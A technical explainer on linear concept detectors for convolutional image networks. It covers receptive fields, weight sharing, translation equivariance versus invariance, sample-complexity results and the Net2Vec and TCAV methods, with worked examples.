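# Locating concepts in convolutional networks with soft masks: shared weights, translation invariance, and presence versus shape

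## Concepts, activation maps and the detectors trained on them

A concept detector is a small model that uses the internal activations of a trained image network to estimate whether and where something a person can name, such as a wheel, an eye or the digit 3, appears in a picture. It is usually linear, which means it applies a threshold to a weighted sum, and building one doesn't change the network. Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to describe the inner workings of neural networks in terms people can check, have developed such detectors since about 2017, mostly for convolutional networks.

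### From image to activation map

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers, one for each of the red, green and blue channels. A convolutional layer slides a small block of weights, called the kernel, across the grid. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the values underneath, over all channels at once, and adds up the products. In most networks, a step called ReLU then sets negative results to zero. Each kernel produces one new grid. A layer has many kernels, which the review chapter *Machine Learning* (2025) calls a filter bank, and their grids are stacked to form the activation map, which has $C$ channels on a grid $H$ positions high and $W$ positions wide. Each position in the map holds $C$ numbers. The number of channels need not match the previous layer, and is often several hundred or more in later layers.

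Meanwhile, the grid shrinks in deeper layers. A layer's stride is the number of positions its kernel moves at each step, and a stride of 2 halves the grid's height and width. Pooling layers, which keep only the maximum or mean of each small neighbourhood, usually have a stride of 2 as well.

The receptive field of a map position is the part of the input image that can influence it. Two stacked 3 × 3 kernels give a receptive field of 5 × 5 pixels, because each of the nine values under the upper kernel already depends on a 3 × 3 patch. For longer stacks there is a standard recursion, which *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) sets out. If layer $l$ has kernel size $k_l$ and stride $s_l$, then

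$$j_l = j_{l-1} \cdot s_l, \qquad r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\, j_{l-1}, \qquad j_0 = r_0 = 1.$$

Here $r_l$ is the width of the receptive field in pixels, and $j_l$, the cumulative stride, is the distance in pixels between the patches of two neighbouring map positions.

In *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, for example, Schwalbe and Schels (2020) trained a small network to classify traffic signs scaled to 48 × 48 pixels. Each of its convolutional blocks consists of a 3 × 3 convolution and a 2 × 2 max pooling. They looked for concepts in the output of the third convolution. With the usual pooling stride of 2, the recursion runs as follows.

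| Layer | Kernel | Stride | Cumulative stride (px) | Receptive field (px) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Pooling 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Convolution 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Pooling 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 18 |

One position in that map depends on a patch 18 pixels across, and its neighbour on a patch 4 pixels further along. A window of $n$ adjacent positions covers $r + (n-1)j$ pixels, so a window 3 positions wide and 4 high covers 26 × 30 pixels of the sign. The fields are much larger in large networks. *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) lists a field of 196 pixels, at a cumulative stride of 16, for the last convolutional layer of VGG, a widely used image classifier. That covers most of a 224-pixel image.

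Each map position corresponds exactly to one image patch if the network does not use padding, the border of zeros that many networks add to keep the grid from shrinking at each convolution. *Localizing Semantic Patches for Accelerating Image Classification* (2022) gives an example in which a 224-pixel image, a 200-pixel receptive field and a stride of 8 produce 4 × 4 positions, each with its own heavily overlapping patch. With padding, the patches for positions near the edge extend past the image and include some of the added zeros. According to *Size Matters* (2021), the receptive field sets only an upper limit on the size of the visual patterns a layer can detect, and a trained network may rely on much less of the patch.

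### What counts as a concept, and why people look for one

*Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of more than thirty methods, defines a semantic concept as a notion that natural language can describe. For image networks, the useful concepts are those a person can use to label an image or a patch of it. A common source of such labels is Broden, a dataset that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled from several older collections for *Network Dissection*. It covers 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Most of the labels mark individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply only to whole images.

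The interesting concepts are mostly ones the network has no output for. A pedestrian detector, for example, draws boxes around people but has no output for heads or legs. If its activations contain information about heads, an engineer can extract it and test the detector against common knowledge, such as that a head usually belongs to a pedestrian. This example comes from Schwalbe and Schels, who worked at the car-parts maker Continental and wanted evidence for a safety case under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Their experiment used only the digits on speed-limit signs and left pedestrians for later. In *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, Schwalbe (2021) trained detectors for legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes on three networks, including Mask R-CNN, a large object detector.

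Safety is only one motive. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, wanted to measure how much a network's prediction of "zebra" depends on stripes, and applied the same method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease. Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021), in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, located eyes, noses and mouths to derive logical rules describing how a network distinguishes normal faces from faces with jumbled features.

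A heatmap of the pixels that mattered for a decision is the more familiar kind of explanation, but it would not serve these purposes well. It applies to only one image, whereas a trained concept detector applies to any image the network can process. A bright spot over an eye also doesn't show whether the decision depended on the eye being present or on it being shut.

### Training a linear detector on frozen activations

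To train a concept detector, someone collects images with and without the concept, runs each through the network up to a chosen layer, and stores the activations. The detector then trains on those activations while the network's own weights stay frozen. A frozen network gives the same activations for an image on every pass, so in the body-part experiments Schwalbe cached most of them at reduced precision to save time.

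Write $\mathbf{z}$ for the activations that the detector receives, $\mathbf{v}$ for its weights and $b$ for a constant, the bias. The score is

$$s = \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{z} + b,$$

and the sigmoid function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$ turns it into a number between 0 and 1. In logistic regression, the most common choice, training adjusts $\mathbf{v}$ and $b$ to reduce the average of $-\log \sigma(s)$ over examples with the concept and of $-\log(1 - \sigma(s))$ over those without it. This pushes scores up where the concept is present and down where it is absent.

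The activations with a score of exactly zero form a hyperplane, a flat boundary. The vector $\mathbf{v}$ is perpendicular to it and points to the side where the concept is. Kim and colleagues named this vector the concept activation vector (CAV), or "concept vector" for short. The face detector in Continental's tutorial *Using a concept model to find an embedding* takes a window of 2 × 2 positions from a Mask R-CNN layer with 1,024 channels, so it has only 4,096 weights and one bias.

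The detectors are deliberately linear, because one with several layers might compute the concept itself from simpler features, and its success would then reveal little about the network. If a weighted sum is enough, the network already represents the information in a form that is easy to extract. However, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) warn in *Probing the Probes* that an accurate detector may have learned to detect something that merely accompanies the concept, such as the road beneath a car.

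### Kinds of label and kinds of input

Schwalbe's review classifies concept detectors by several criteria. The two that matter most for position are what the label describes and how much of the activation map the detector uses for each prediction.

An image-level label records only whether the concept occurs somewhere in the image. A window-level label records whether a window at a given position is centred on the concept. Pixel-level labels mark each pixel as inside or outside the concept, which gives a binary mask showing its outline. Pixel masks take the most work to produce, but they are the most flexible because the coarser labels can be derived from them.

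The detector may take as input the whole activation map, a window of neighbouring positions, or a single position. The review calls a single position a "pixel", meaning a pixel of the activation map, which can correspond to a large patch of the image. The choice of input determines how many weights the detector has to learn and whether it can have different weights for the same channel in different parts of the image.

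Most of the field's vocabulary comes from three methods from 2017 and 2018. Network Dissection, by Bau and colleagues, treats each individual channel as a finished detector and scores how well its strongest activations overlap with each concept's pixel masks. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) also uses pixel masks but learns a weighted combination of all the channels, with the same weights at every map position. TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), by Kim and colleagues, flattens the entire map into one vector and learns from image-level labels. The digit detector of Schwalbe and Schels falls between these, using windows for both its input and its labels. The last column below gives the number of weights each method would need on a map of 1,024 channels and 25 × 25 positions, excluding the bias.

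| Method | Label | Input | Weights to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Pixel-level | Single position, one channel | None |
| Net2Vec (outline task) | Pixel-level | Single position | 1,024 |
| Schwalbe and Schels | Window-level | Window of 3 × 4 | 12,288 |
| TCAV | Image-level | Whole map | 640,000 |

Label and input usually go together, but they don't have to. Fong and Vedaldi also trained detectors on image-level labels, first averaging each channel over all positions to keep the number of weights at one per channel. Obtaining pixel masks from a whole-map, image-level detector is harder. The review describes an attempt to do this by tracing which parts of the input had influenced the detector, and rates the results as mediocre.

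### Equivariance and invariance

Two properties are easy to confuse here. Let $g$ be a translation, an operation that moves the content of an image or map by some distance, and let $f$ be any function of the image or map. In the notation of *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021),

$$f(g(I)) = g(f(I)) \quad \text{(equivariance)}, \qquad f(g(I)) = f(I) \quad \text{(invariance)}.$$

With an equivariant function, moving the input moves the output by the same amount. With an invariant one, the output stays as it was.

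Take a map with one channel and a single row of five positions, holding the values 0, 3, 0, 0, 0. A detector with the weight 2 and the bias −4, applied at each position, gives the scores −4, 2, −4, −4, −4. Now move the content two places to the right, to 0, 0, 0, 3, 0. The scores become −4, −4, −4, 2, −4: the same numbers, two places further on. The row of scores is equivariant. Its maximum is 2 in both cases, so the maximum is invariant. (Had the content moved off the end of the row, both statements would have failed, which is why careful definitions set edge effects aside.)

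A detector that applies the same weights everywhere is therefore equivariant, and it needs a further step, such as taking the maximum, to make its answer invariant. Papers on concept detectors often ignore this distinction. Schwalbe and Schels write that a convolutional layer introduces "translation invariance", but their layer outputs a map whose high values move with the digit, which is strictly equivariance. Their usage is partly justified, because the result for a given window's contents does not depend on where the window lies. The same confusion is common well outside this literature, and Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation, but They Can Learn*, name it as one source of the mistaken belief that convolutional networks are invariant by design. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues correctly call their classifiers translation-invariant,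 because they sum each channel over all positions before the detector receives it.

Sharing weights also guarantees equivariance only for moves by whole grid steps. McGreivy and Hakim (2022), in *Convolutional layers are equivariant to discrete shifts but not continuous translations*, propose using "shift" for such moves and "translation" for continuous ones, a sensible distinction that most authors ignore. The guarantee covers only the step from activation map to score. Whether the activation map itself moves consistently with the image depends on the network that produces it.

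### Two meanings of "soft mask"

A hard mask contains only zeros and ones, while a soft mask can also contain values between them. In work on concept detectors, the term "soft mask" can describe two different objects.

One is the detector's output, a graded map of where the concept seems to be. Passing the five scores above through the sigmoid gives about 0.02, 0.88, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02. The documentation of Continental's *ConceptDetectionModel2D*, a software class for window detectors, describes its output as a heatmap showing which window centres belong to the concept.

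The other is a training target. The detector can train on a graded value at each place instead of a yes or no, such as the degree to which a box centred there overlaps the labelled region, which Continental's *BatchIoUEncode2D* computes. These target values are measured from the label, unlike the values in a predicted mask, which are estimates and may be wrong.

Concept models can learn to produce soft outputs from binary targets. Those in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic* (2022) were trained only on binary masks and output confidence values between 0 and 1, whereas Schwalbe and Schels also tried graded targets.

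## Building the detector as a convolution kernel

A detector that locates a concept needs a score for every map position. The simplest way to get these scores is to compute the same weighted sum at each position, as a convolutional layer with one output channel does. Schwalbe and Schels built their digit detector this way and used the kernel's weights as the concept vector. A few lines of algebra show to what extent such a detector is independent of position.

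### One score for each position

Let $A_{c,i,j}$ be the activation of channel $c$ in row $i$ and column $j$ of the map. The kernel has a weight $v_{c,p,q}$ for each channel $c$ and each offset $(p,q)$ inside its window. The score at position $(i,j)$ is

$$s_{i,j} = b + \sum_{c}\sum_{p,q} v_{c,p,q}\, A_{c,\,i+p,\,j+q}.$$

This is the dot product $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}+b$ from before, with $\mathbf{z}$ now standing for the activations in the window at $(i,j)$. A 1 × 1 kernel has only one offset, so its score is $b + \sum_c v_c A_{c,i,j}$. (Textbooks usually define convolution with $i-p$ in place of $i+p$. That only mirrors the kernel, which makes no difference when training sets the weights.)

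The weights have an index for the channel and an index for the place inside the window, but none for $i$ or $j$. A flattened probe, by contrast, computes a single score for the whole map,

$$s = b + \sum_{c,i,j} w_{c,i,j}\, A_{c,i,j},$$

and its weights do depend on $i$ and $j$. Sharing is therefore part of what a kernel is, and training has no influence on it. No set of images can teach a kernel to prefer the top left corner, because it has no weight that applies only there. A flattened probe may end up with equal weights at all positions, but only if its training data happen to push it that way.

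### Shifting the map shifts the scores

Move the content of the map by $t_1$ rows and $t_2$ columns, so that $A'_{c,i,j} = A_{c,\,i-t_1,\,j-t_2}$, and ignore the borders for now. The new scores are

$$s'_{i,j} = b + \sum_{c}\sum_{p,q} v_{c,p,q}\, A_{c,\,(i-t_1)+p,\,(j-t_2)+q} = s_{i-t_1,\,j-t_2}.$$

The middle expression is, by definition, the old score at $(i-t_1, j-t_2)$. The equality holds because both positions use the same weights. If each position had its own weights, the sum would pair the old activations with the wrong weights, and the equality would generally fail. The sigmoid acts on each score separately, so the predicted soft mask shifts along with the scores. Kondor and Trivedi (2018), in *On the Generalization of Equivariance and Convolution in Neural Networks*, use the same substitution to prove equivariance for a much wider family of transformations, including rotations of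 images on a sphere.

The shifted score map contains the same numbers as before in different places. Any summary that ignores their order therefore stays the same:

$$\max_{i,j} s'_{i,j} = \max_{i,j} s_{i,j}, \qquad \operatorname{mean}_{i,j}\, s'_{i,j} = \operatorname{mean}_{i,j}\, s_{i,j}.$$

Here is a small example with two channels, one row of five positions, weights of 1 for channel a and −0.5 for channel b, and no bias.

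| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel a | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel b | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel a, shifted by one | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel b, shifted by one | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Score after the shift | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

The scores move one place to the right, but their maximum stays at 1.5 and their mean stays at 0. A flattened probe with weight 1 for channel a at position 2 and zero everywhere else scores 2 before the shift and 0 after it, although the content of the map is the same. It measures whether channel a is active at position 2, which helps only if the concept always appears there.

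### Where the borders interfere

Mathematicians avoid borders in two ways. Kondor and Trivedi extend the image to an infinite plane and fill everything outside it with zeros. *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (Jespersen, 2026) uses a periodic grid, on which anything that leaves on the right comes back on the left.

A real activation map has edges, so when its content shifts, some of it drops off one side and new content enters on the other. The equality $s'_{i,j} = s_{i-t_1,j-t_2}$ therefore holds only where both windows lie inside the map. On a 7 × 7 map, a shift by one column preserves 42 of the 49 scores of a 1 × 1 kernel. A 3 × 3 kernel without padding produces only 25 scores on the same map, and the shift preserves 20 of them.

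A shift leaves the maximum unchanged as long as the highest-scoring window stays in the map and no higher-scoring one enters, but the mean can change whenever anything enters or leaves. If the example's original content moves three places to the right, the 3 in channel b drops off the end and the scores become 0, 0, 0, 0, 1.5. The maximum is still 1.5, but the mean has risen from 0 to 0.3. After one more step, the maximum falls to 0. Padding inside the network also affects the scores, because it alters activations near the edge before they reach the detector.

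### Why an equivariant linear detector must be a convolution

A kernel is one way to get equivariant scores, and on a grid without borders it is the only linear way. Jespersen gives a short proof for a periodic row of $N$ positions with one channel. Any linear map from the row of activations to a row of scores is an $N \times N$ matrix $\mathbf{L}$, where $L_{m,n}$ is the weight of the activation at position $n$ in the score at position $m$. Let $T_t$ be the matrix that shifts a row by $t$ places. In this notation, equivariance means that for every $t$

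$$\mathbf{L}\,T_t = T_t\,\mathbf{L}.$$

The entry in row $m$ and column $n$ is $L_{m,\,n+t}$ on the left and $L_{m-t,\,n}$ on the right. Replacing $n$ by $n-t$ gives $L_{m,n} = L_{m-t,\,n-t}$, so an entry keeps its value when both of its indices move by the same amount. It can therefore depend only on the difference $m-n$. Writing it as $g[m-n]$, the score at position $m$ is

$$\sum_n g[m-n]\,x[n],$$

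which is a convolution of the activations $x$ with the kernel $g$. For $N=3$ the matrix is

$$\mathbf{L} = \begin{pmatrix} g_0 & g_2 & g_1 \\ g_1 & g_0 & g_2 \\ g_2 & g_1 & g_0 \end{pmatrix},$$

with nine entries but only three different weights.

The result extends to several channels because a linear map from $C$ channels to one score map is a sum of $C$ such matrices, one per channel. When only one channel of the input is non-zero, only its matrix contributes, so each matrix must commute with shifts on its own and is therefore a convolution. *Theoretical Aspects of Group Equivariant Neural Networks* (2020) contains the same extension for more general transformations, provided they don't mix the channels. Translations meet this condition because they move every channel in the same way. Any bias must also be the same at every position, because otherwise shifting the input would not shift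 the whole output with it.

Kondor and Trivedi prove more generally that a network made of linear layers and pointwise functions such as ReLU is equivariant to a compact group of transformations if and only if every layer is a generalised convolution. Translations of an infinite plane don't form a compact group, but Kondor and Trivedi note that their analysis covers this case with small modifications.

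These proofs don't require the kernel to be small. As Jespersen points out, it could span the whole grid and still be equivariant. Its size depends instead on how much of the surroundings the detector needs to recognise the concept.

The same reasoning also settles when a flattened probe is invariant. Suppose its single score must stay the same under every shift of a periodic map. Then $w_{c,i,j}$ must equal $w_{c,\,i-t_1,\,j-t_2}$ for all shifts, so each channel has the same weight $w_c$ everywhere and

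$$s = b + \sum_c w_c \sum_{i,j} A_{c,i,j}.$$

A linear detector is fully translation invariant only if it sums each channel over the map and then takes a weighted sum of the totals. Any other invariant detector needs a non-linear step, such as taking the maximum score across positions.

### Counting the weights

The last convolutional map of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has 2,048 channels on a grid of 7 × 7 positions. A flattened probe for it has 2,048 × 7 × 7 = 100,352 weights, a 3 × 3 kernel has 18,432 and a 1 × 1 kernel has 2,048. The flattened probe is 49 times as large as the 1 × 1 kernel because the grid has 49 positions, so the ratio grows on finer grids. A kernel also works on maps of any size, whereas a flattened probe fits only the grid it was trained on.

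There are three ways to produce a 7 × 7 score map. A convolutional detector uses one weight vector for all positions. A locally connected detector uses the same windows but has separate weights for each, which requires 100,352 weights for 1 × 1 windows. In a fully connected detector, every score depends on the entire map, which raises the number of weights to 4,917,248. Theorists have compared these designs by the number of training examples they need.

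### How sharing reduces the number of examples

The intuition that fewer weights need fewer examples is hard to prove, because a fully connected model can imitate a convolution exactly by setting the right weights equal and the others to zero. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, therefore argue that any proof must account for how the model is trained. They use a symmetry of ordinary gradient descent. If a fully connected network's initial weights are drawn from a Gaussian distribution, rotating all training and test inputs in the same way leaves its predictions unchanged.

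In their simplest example, each input has $d$ coordinates, only one of which is non-zero, and the label is the sign of that coordinate. With fewer than $d/2$ training examples, at least half of the test inputs have their non-zero coordinate at a position that was never non-zero in training. The prediction for such an input can't depend on the sign, so the overall error is at least 25%. A flattened probe has a similar problem when a concept appears at a position where it never appeared in the training images. A detector with one shared weight could learn the sign task from a single example.

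Another of their tasks resembles texture recognition. In a row of $d$ pixels, two are white, and the label records whether they are adjacent or have one pixel between them. Fully connected networks need at least $d/10$ examples to bring the expected error down to 25%, and this bound also holds for Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent. A two-layer convolutional network that fits its training data needs only $\log_2(1/\delta) + 2$ examples to make no errors with probability $1-\delta$. Nine examples are therefore enough for a probability of 99%, regardless of the row's length.

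*How Many Samples are Needed* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2018) analyses a model that is almost exactly a pooled concept detector. The model applies one linear filter to successive segments of the input and adds up the results. If each segment holds the channel values of one map position, this is a 1 × 1 kernel with summed scores. To reach an error of $\epsilon$, the model needs on the order of $m/\epsilon^2$ examples, where $m$ is the number of filter weights. A fully connected model needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$, where $d$ is the size of the whole input. On the ResNet-50 map, the ratio $d/m$ would again be 49.

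That comparison is weaker than it looks because, as Li and colleagues object, the two bounds apply to different sets of tasks. The bound for fully connected models concerns learning arbitrary linear classifiers, most of which no convolution could represent, so a flattened probe might do better than that bound on the tasks a convolution can solve. The analysis also assumes inputs with a mean of zero, which ReLU activations don't have because they are never negative. The upper bound for the shared filter still holds under the stated conditions, and it grows with the size of the filter but only logarithmically with the size of the map.

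Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, compared all three designs on the same task. Each input has $k$ patches of $d$ numbers. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed pattern with a positive or negative sign, and the others contain only noise. The label is the sign. Lahoti and colleagues criticise the best-known result of Li and colleagues, a gap between $d^2$ and a constant, because it depends on an interaction between two halves of the input and so doesn't resemble a movable object in an image. With $k = 49$ and $d = 2{,}048$, their networks have the same numbers of weights as the three detectors above.

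| Design | Weights on the 7 × 7 map | Order of examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 4,917,248 | At least $k^2 d$ |
| Locally connected | 100,352 | At least $kd$ |
| Convolutional | 2,048 | At most $k + d$ |

These orders leave out constants, logarithms and the noise level, so they don't predict how many images a real detector needs, but they do show why some networks need more than others. A fully connected network has to learn which inputs belong to the same patch, and then learn the pattern separately for each patch. A locally connected network has the patches built in but still learns the pattern $k$ times. A convolutional network learns it once, from all patches together. A flattened probe is essentially the locally connected network without its non-linear step, so it should also have to learn the pattern separately at each position.

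Sharing what a model learns across positions helps only if the concept occurs at more than one position. *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (2020) includes a task on which locally connected networks do as well as convolutional ones. Lahoti and colleagues attribute this to the task, in which the label depends on one group of neighbouring inputs and translation invariance plays no part.

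The similarity between positions also matters. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, trained convolutional and locally connected networks to reproduce the output of a fixed convolutional network, using a fresh random input at each step. They used few positions and very many features at each, a setting they consider natural for deeper layers. When the $P$ positions are uncorrelated, both networks follow the same learning curve, but the locally connected one takes exactly $P$ times as many steps, because each input gives the shared kernel a correction from all $P$ positions and each separate kernel a correction from only one.

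Correlated positions can reduce or even reverse this advantage. With noisy labels and equal, small learning rates, the locally connected network has lower error, because a shared kernel's mistakes at different positions tend to go in the same direction and add up. When Mori and Weber tuned the learning rate for each network, the locally connected one did better after short training with strong correlations, and the convolutional one did better after long training. This matters for concept detectors because neighbouring positions in a deep layer have largely overlapping receptive fields. However, the model gives every pair of positions the same correlation, while in natural images correlation declines with distance, so its results don't establish which network would do better on a real activation map.

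Training on shifted copies of the data can give the same benefit as building the symmetry into the weights. *Symmetry-Aware Feature Learning* (Waber, Piccolo and colleagues, 2026) studies a pattern that occurs in $r$ shifted versions. A network without shared weights needs about $r$ times as many examples to find the pattern as one with them, unless it trains on all $r$ shifted copies of every example. By analogy, someone with a flattened probe and a 7 × 7 map could train the probe on 49 shifted copies of each activation map. This would take more computation, and all 100,352 weights would still have to be stored. The paper's proof assumes periodic shifts and Gaussian inputs, so the borders would again make the match imperfect.

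Behboodi and Cesa (2024), in *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks*, found that some non-equivariant forms of weight sharing give similar bounds on the error for new data. Part of the saving may therefore come from having fewer independent weights rather than from symmetry.

### Net2Vec, a kernel of size 1 × 1

Net2Vec, by Fong and Vedaldi, is the standard example of a 1 × 1 concept kernel. For its outline task, it first turns every channel into a map of zeros and ones. Each channel $c$ has a threshold $T_c$, set so that the channel exceeds it at only 0.5% of all positions across all images. A weighted sum and a sigmoid then give the predicted soft mask:

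$$M_{i,j} = \sigma\Big(\sum_c w_c\,[A_{c,i,j} > T_c]\Big),$$

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The thresholds are the same at every position, so the thresholded map shifts with the activations and the equivariance proof still applies. The formula has no bias. A position where no channel passes its threshold therefore always gets the value 0.5, whatever the weights, and 0.5 is also the cut-off that Fong and Vedaldi use to turn the soft mask into a hard one.

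Training compares the soft mask $M$ with the labelled mask $Y$. Summed over the pixels of each image and averaged over the $N$ training images, the printed loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum \big[\alpha\, M\,Y + (1-\alpha)(1-M)(1-Y)\big].$$

The weight $\alpha$ is 1 minus the average share of the image that the concept covers. If a concept covers 5% of the image on average, $\alpha$ is 0.95 and each concept pixel counts 19 times as much as a background pixel. The two groups then have equal total weight, so the detector can't do well by predicting background everywhere. Fong and Vedaldi describe this loss as binary cross-entropy, but the printed formula has no logarithm. Schwalbe and Schels derived a loss of the same form from the Net2Vec source code. They also tried applying the weighting to true cross-entropy, but found it numerically unstable.

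Fong and Vedaldi trained such a detector for each of the 682 Broden concepts that have pixel masks, on every convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Each detector trained for 30 passes over the images that contain its concept. They compared each detector with the best single channel, the special case where all weights except one are zero. They scored both by set IoU, the total overlap of predicted and labelled masks over all validation images divided by their total union.

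On average, combinations clearly beat single channels, by a factor of up to four for some colours. In the first layer, the learned combination did at least as well as the best channel for 91.6% of concepts, but this share fell to 75.7% in the fifth. On the presence task, the share stayed between 85% and 90% in all layers. Single channels also failed completely on many images, often because no activation passed the threshold.

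To find out how many channels a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi kept only those with the largest absolute weights and trained new weights for them. In the fifth layer, which has 256 channels, performance at outlining concepts peaked at 8 channels for materials and object parts, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. Performance at detecting presence levelled off by about 50 channels for most categories and by about 15 for scenes. A concept is therefore usually spread over several channels but rarely over all of them. Schwalbe and Schels's results for digit kernels are consistent with this, since setting more than half of the weights to zero improved performance.

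These numbers reflect both how the network represents the concept and how well training works. For materials and parts, outline performance dropped when more channels were available, although a larger set can always reproduce a smaller one by using zero weights. Fong and Vedaldi attribute the drop to less stable training. They give similar explanations for the concepts where a single channel did better, most of which had between 10 and 100 training images or covered less than 1% of the image on average. Of the 133 concepts that failed on the presence task in the fifth layer, 103 had 20 or fewer positive training images. So even 256 shared weights are enough to overfit when labelled images are this scarce.

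Channels aren't specific to single concepts either. One channel in the fifth layer responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, and about 15% of the channels in the first layer were each the best single channel for at least 20 concepts on the outline task. This is a reason to describe a concept by its whole weight vector. Fong and Vedaldi tried adding and subtracting these vectors, as researchers do with word embeddings. "Grass" plus "blue" minus "green" was closest to "sky", but the cosine similarity was only 0.17, where 1 means the same direction.

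### Averaging activations is the same as averaging scores

Net2Vec's classifier for the presence task, which works on channel averages, looks like a different kind of detector because it has no score map. But the order of the two sums makes no difference:

$$b + \sum_c w_c \Big(\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} A_{c,i,j}\Big) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\Big(b + \sum_c w_c A_{c,i,j}\Big) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} s_{i,j}.$$

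The left side is the classifier's score for the image, and the right side is the mean of a 1 × 1 kernel's score map. In the worked example, the two channels average 0.4 and 0.8, so the classifier's score is 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0, which is also the mean of the five scores. This is the same invariant linear detector as in the converse proof, up to the constant factor $HW$.

Both Net2Vec tasks thus learn one weight per channel and use it at every position. They differ mainly in whether each label covers a pixel or an image, and in the corresponding loss. The smaller differences are that the presence task uses unthresholded activations, includes a bias, and also trains on images without the concept.

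The identity holds only before the sigmoid, since the mean of several sigmoid values generally differs from the sigmoid of their mean. It also doesn't hold for the maximum. In the example, the largest values in the two channels are 2 and 3, which give 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, but the largest score is 1.5.

For larger kernels, the mean has a less welcome effect. On a grid without borders, every weight of a 3 × 4 kernel meets every activation of its channel exactly once, so the mean score is

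$$b + \sum_c \Big(\sum_{p,q} v_{c,p,q}\Big)\,\bar{A}_c,$$

where $\bar{A}_c$ is the average of channel $c$. Only the sum of the twelve weights for each channel matters. Anything the kernel has learned about which part sits above or beside another cancels out, and a 1 × 1 kernel would give the same result.

The two tasks use weights of the same form but produce different concept vectors. In the fifth layer, Fong and Vedaldi found that the nearest neighbours of "dog" were "cat" and "horse" for the outline vectors, with cosine similarities of 0.81 and 0.73, and "muzzle" and "paw" for the presence vectors, with 0.73 and 0.65. This is probably because training on image-level labels favours any channel that tends to be active when a dog is in the picture, including channels for its parts, while training on pixel masks favours channels that are active across the animal's whole body.

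## Choosing between outline and presence, and the window each needs

A shared kernel scores a window using only its activations, so the window's position doesn't affect the score. But if two objects with different labels produce the same activations in a window, no choice of weights can separate them. How often that happens depends on how much of the image the window covers and on what the detector has to predict.

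### Why a 3 and a 5 can get the same score

The lower halves of a 3 and a 5 look alike. A window that covers only this part of a speed-limit sign contains nearly the same activations for both digits, so a detector for "3" has to give both nearly the same score. Schwalbe and Schels used this example to explain why their detector needed a larger window than Net2Vec's single position.

More training images don't help. Suppose that a certain window content belongs to the concept in a share $p$ of the cases where it occurs. The detector has to output one value $m$ for all of them, and its average cross-entropy loss on these windows is

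$$-p\log m-(1-p)\log(1-m),$$

which is smallest at $m=p$. If 3s and 5s are equally common, the best output for a lower half is 0.5, and any yes-or-no answer is wrong half the time. The detector doesn't have to be linear for this to hold, since a deep network that processes each window separately would face the same limit. Only a larger window, or activations that contain more of the surroundings, can remove it.

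An outline detector has to classify each position using only that position's window. This works well for grass, since almost any patch of lawn looks like grass. But a patch from the side of a white bus may show only white paint, which could also come from a van or a wall. Small windows therefore work best for concepts with a distinctive texture or colour throughout. When a concept is defined by its form, the detector tends to learn whatever texture usually comes with it. Schwalbe calls this texture bias and attributes it to a mismatch between the size of the concept and the detector's receptive field.

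Results from different layers fit this account. Schwalbe's doctoral thesis, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (2022), cites Fong and Vedaldi's finding that colours and textures are easier to detect in early layers, where receptive fields are small, while shapes such as object parts are easier to detect in later layers. But later layers also compute more complex features, so receptive field size may be only part of the reason.

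### Belonging to a concept or being at its centre

In Net2Vec's outline task, the detector predicts whether each position belongs to the concept. Schwalbe and Schels instead had it predict whether each position is the centre of a window that contains the concept, and they found that this objective generalised best. The detector has the same form in both cases, and only the training labels differ.

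Detecting whether a concept is centred at a pixel requires a smaller window than drawing its outline. The digits on the scaled traffic signs are 12 pixels wide and 18 high, so a window of that size contains the whole digit when centred on it. To draw an outline, the detector also has to be correct at the digit's edges. From a pixel on the left or right edge, the digit extends 11 pixels towards the opposite edge. A symmetric window that contains the whole digit from either edge therefore has to be 23 pixels wide and, by the same reasoning, 35 high. In general, a concept $w$ pixels wide needs a window $2w-1$ pixels wide, and applying the same rule to the height makes the area almost four times as large. A smaller window can work if part of the concept is enough to identify it, but the window then has to contain such a part at every position.

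Detecting presence anywhere in the image is easier still, because a detector that takes the maximum over all positions needs only one window with clear evidence. The upper half of a 5 can be enough to detect the digit, as long as the ambiguous windows over the lower half score lower.

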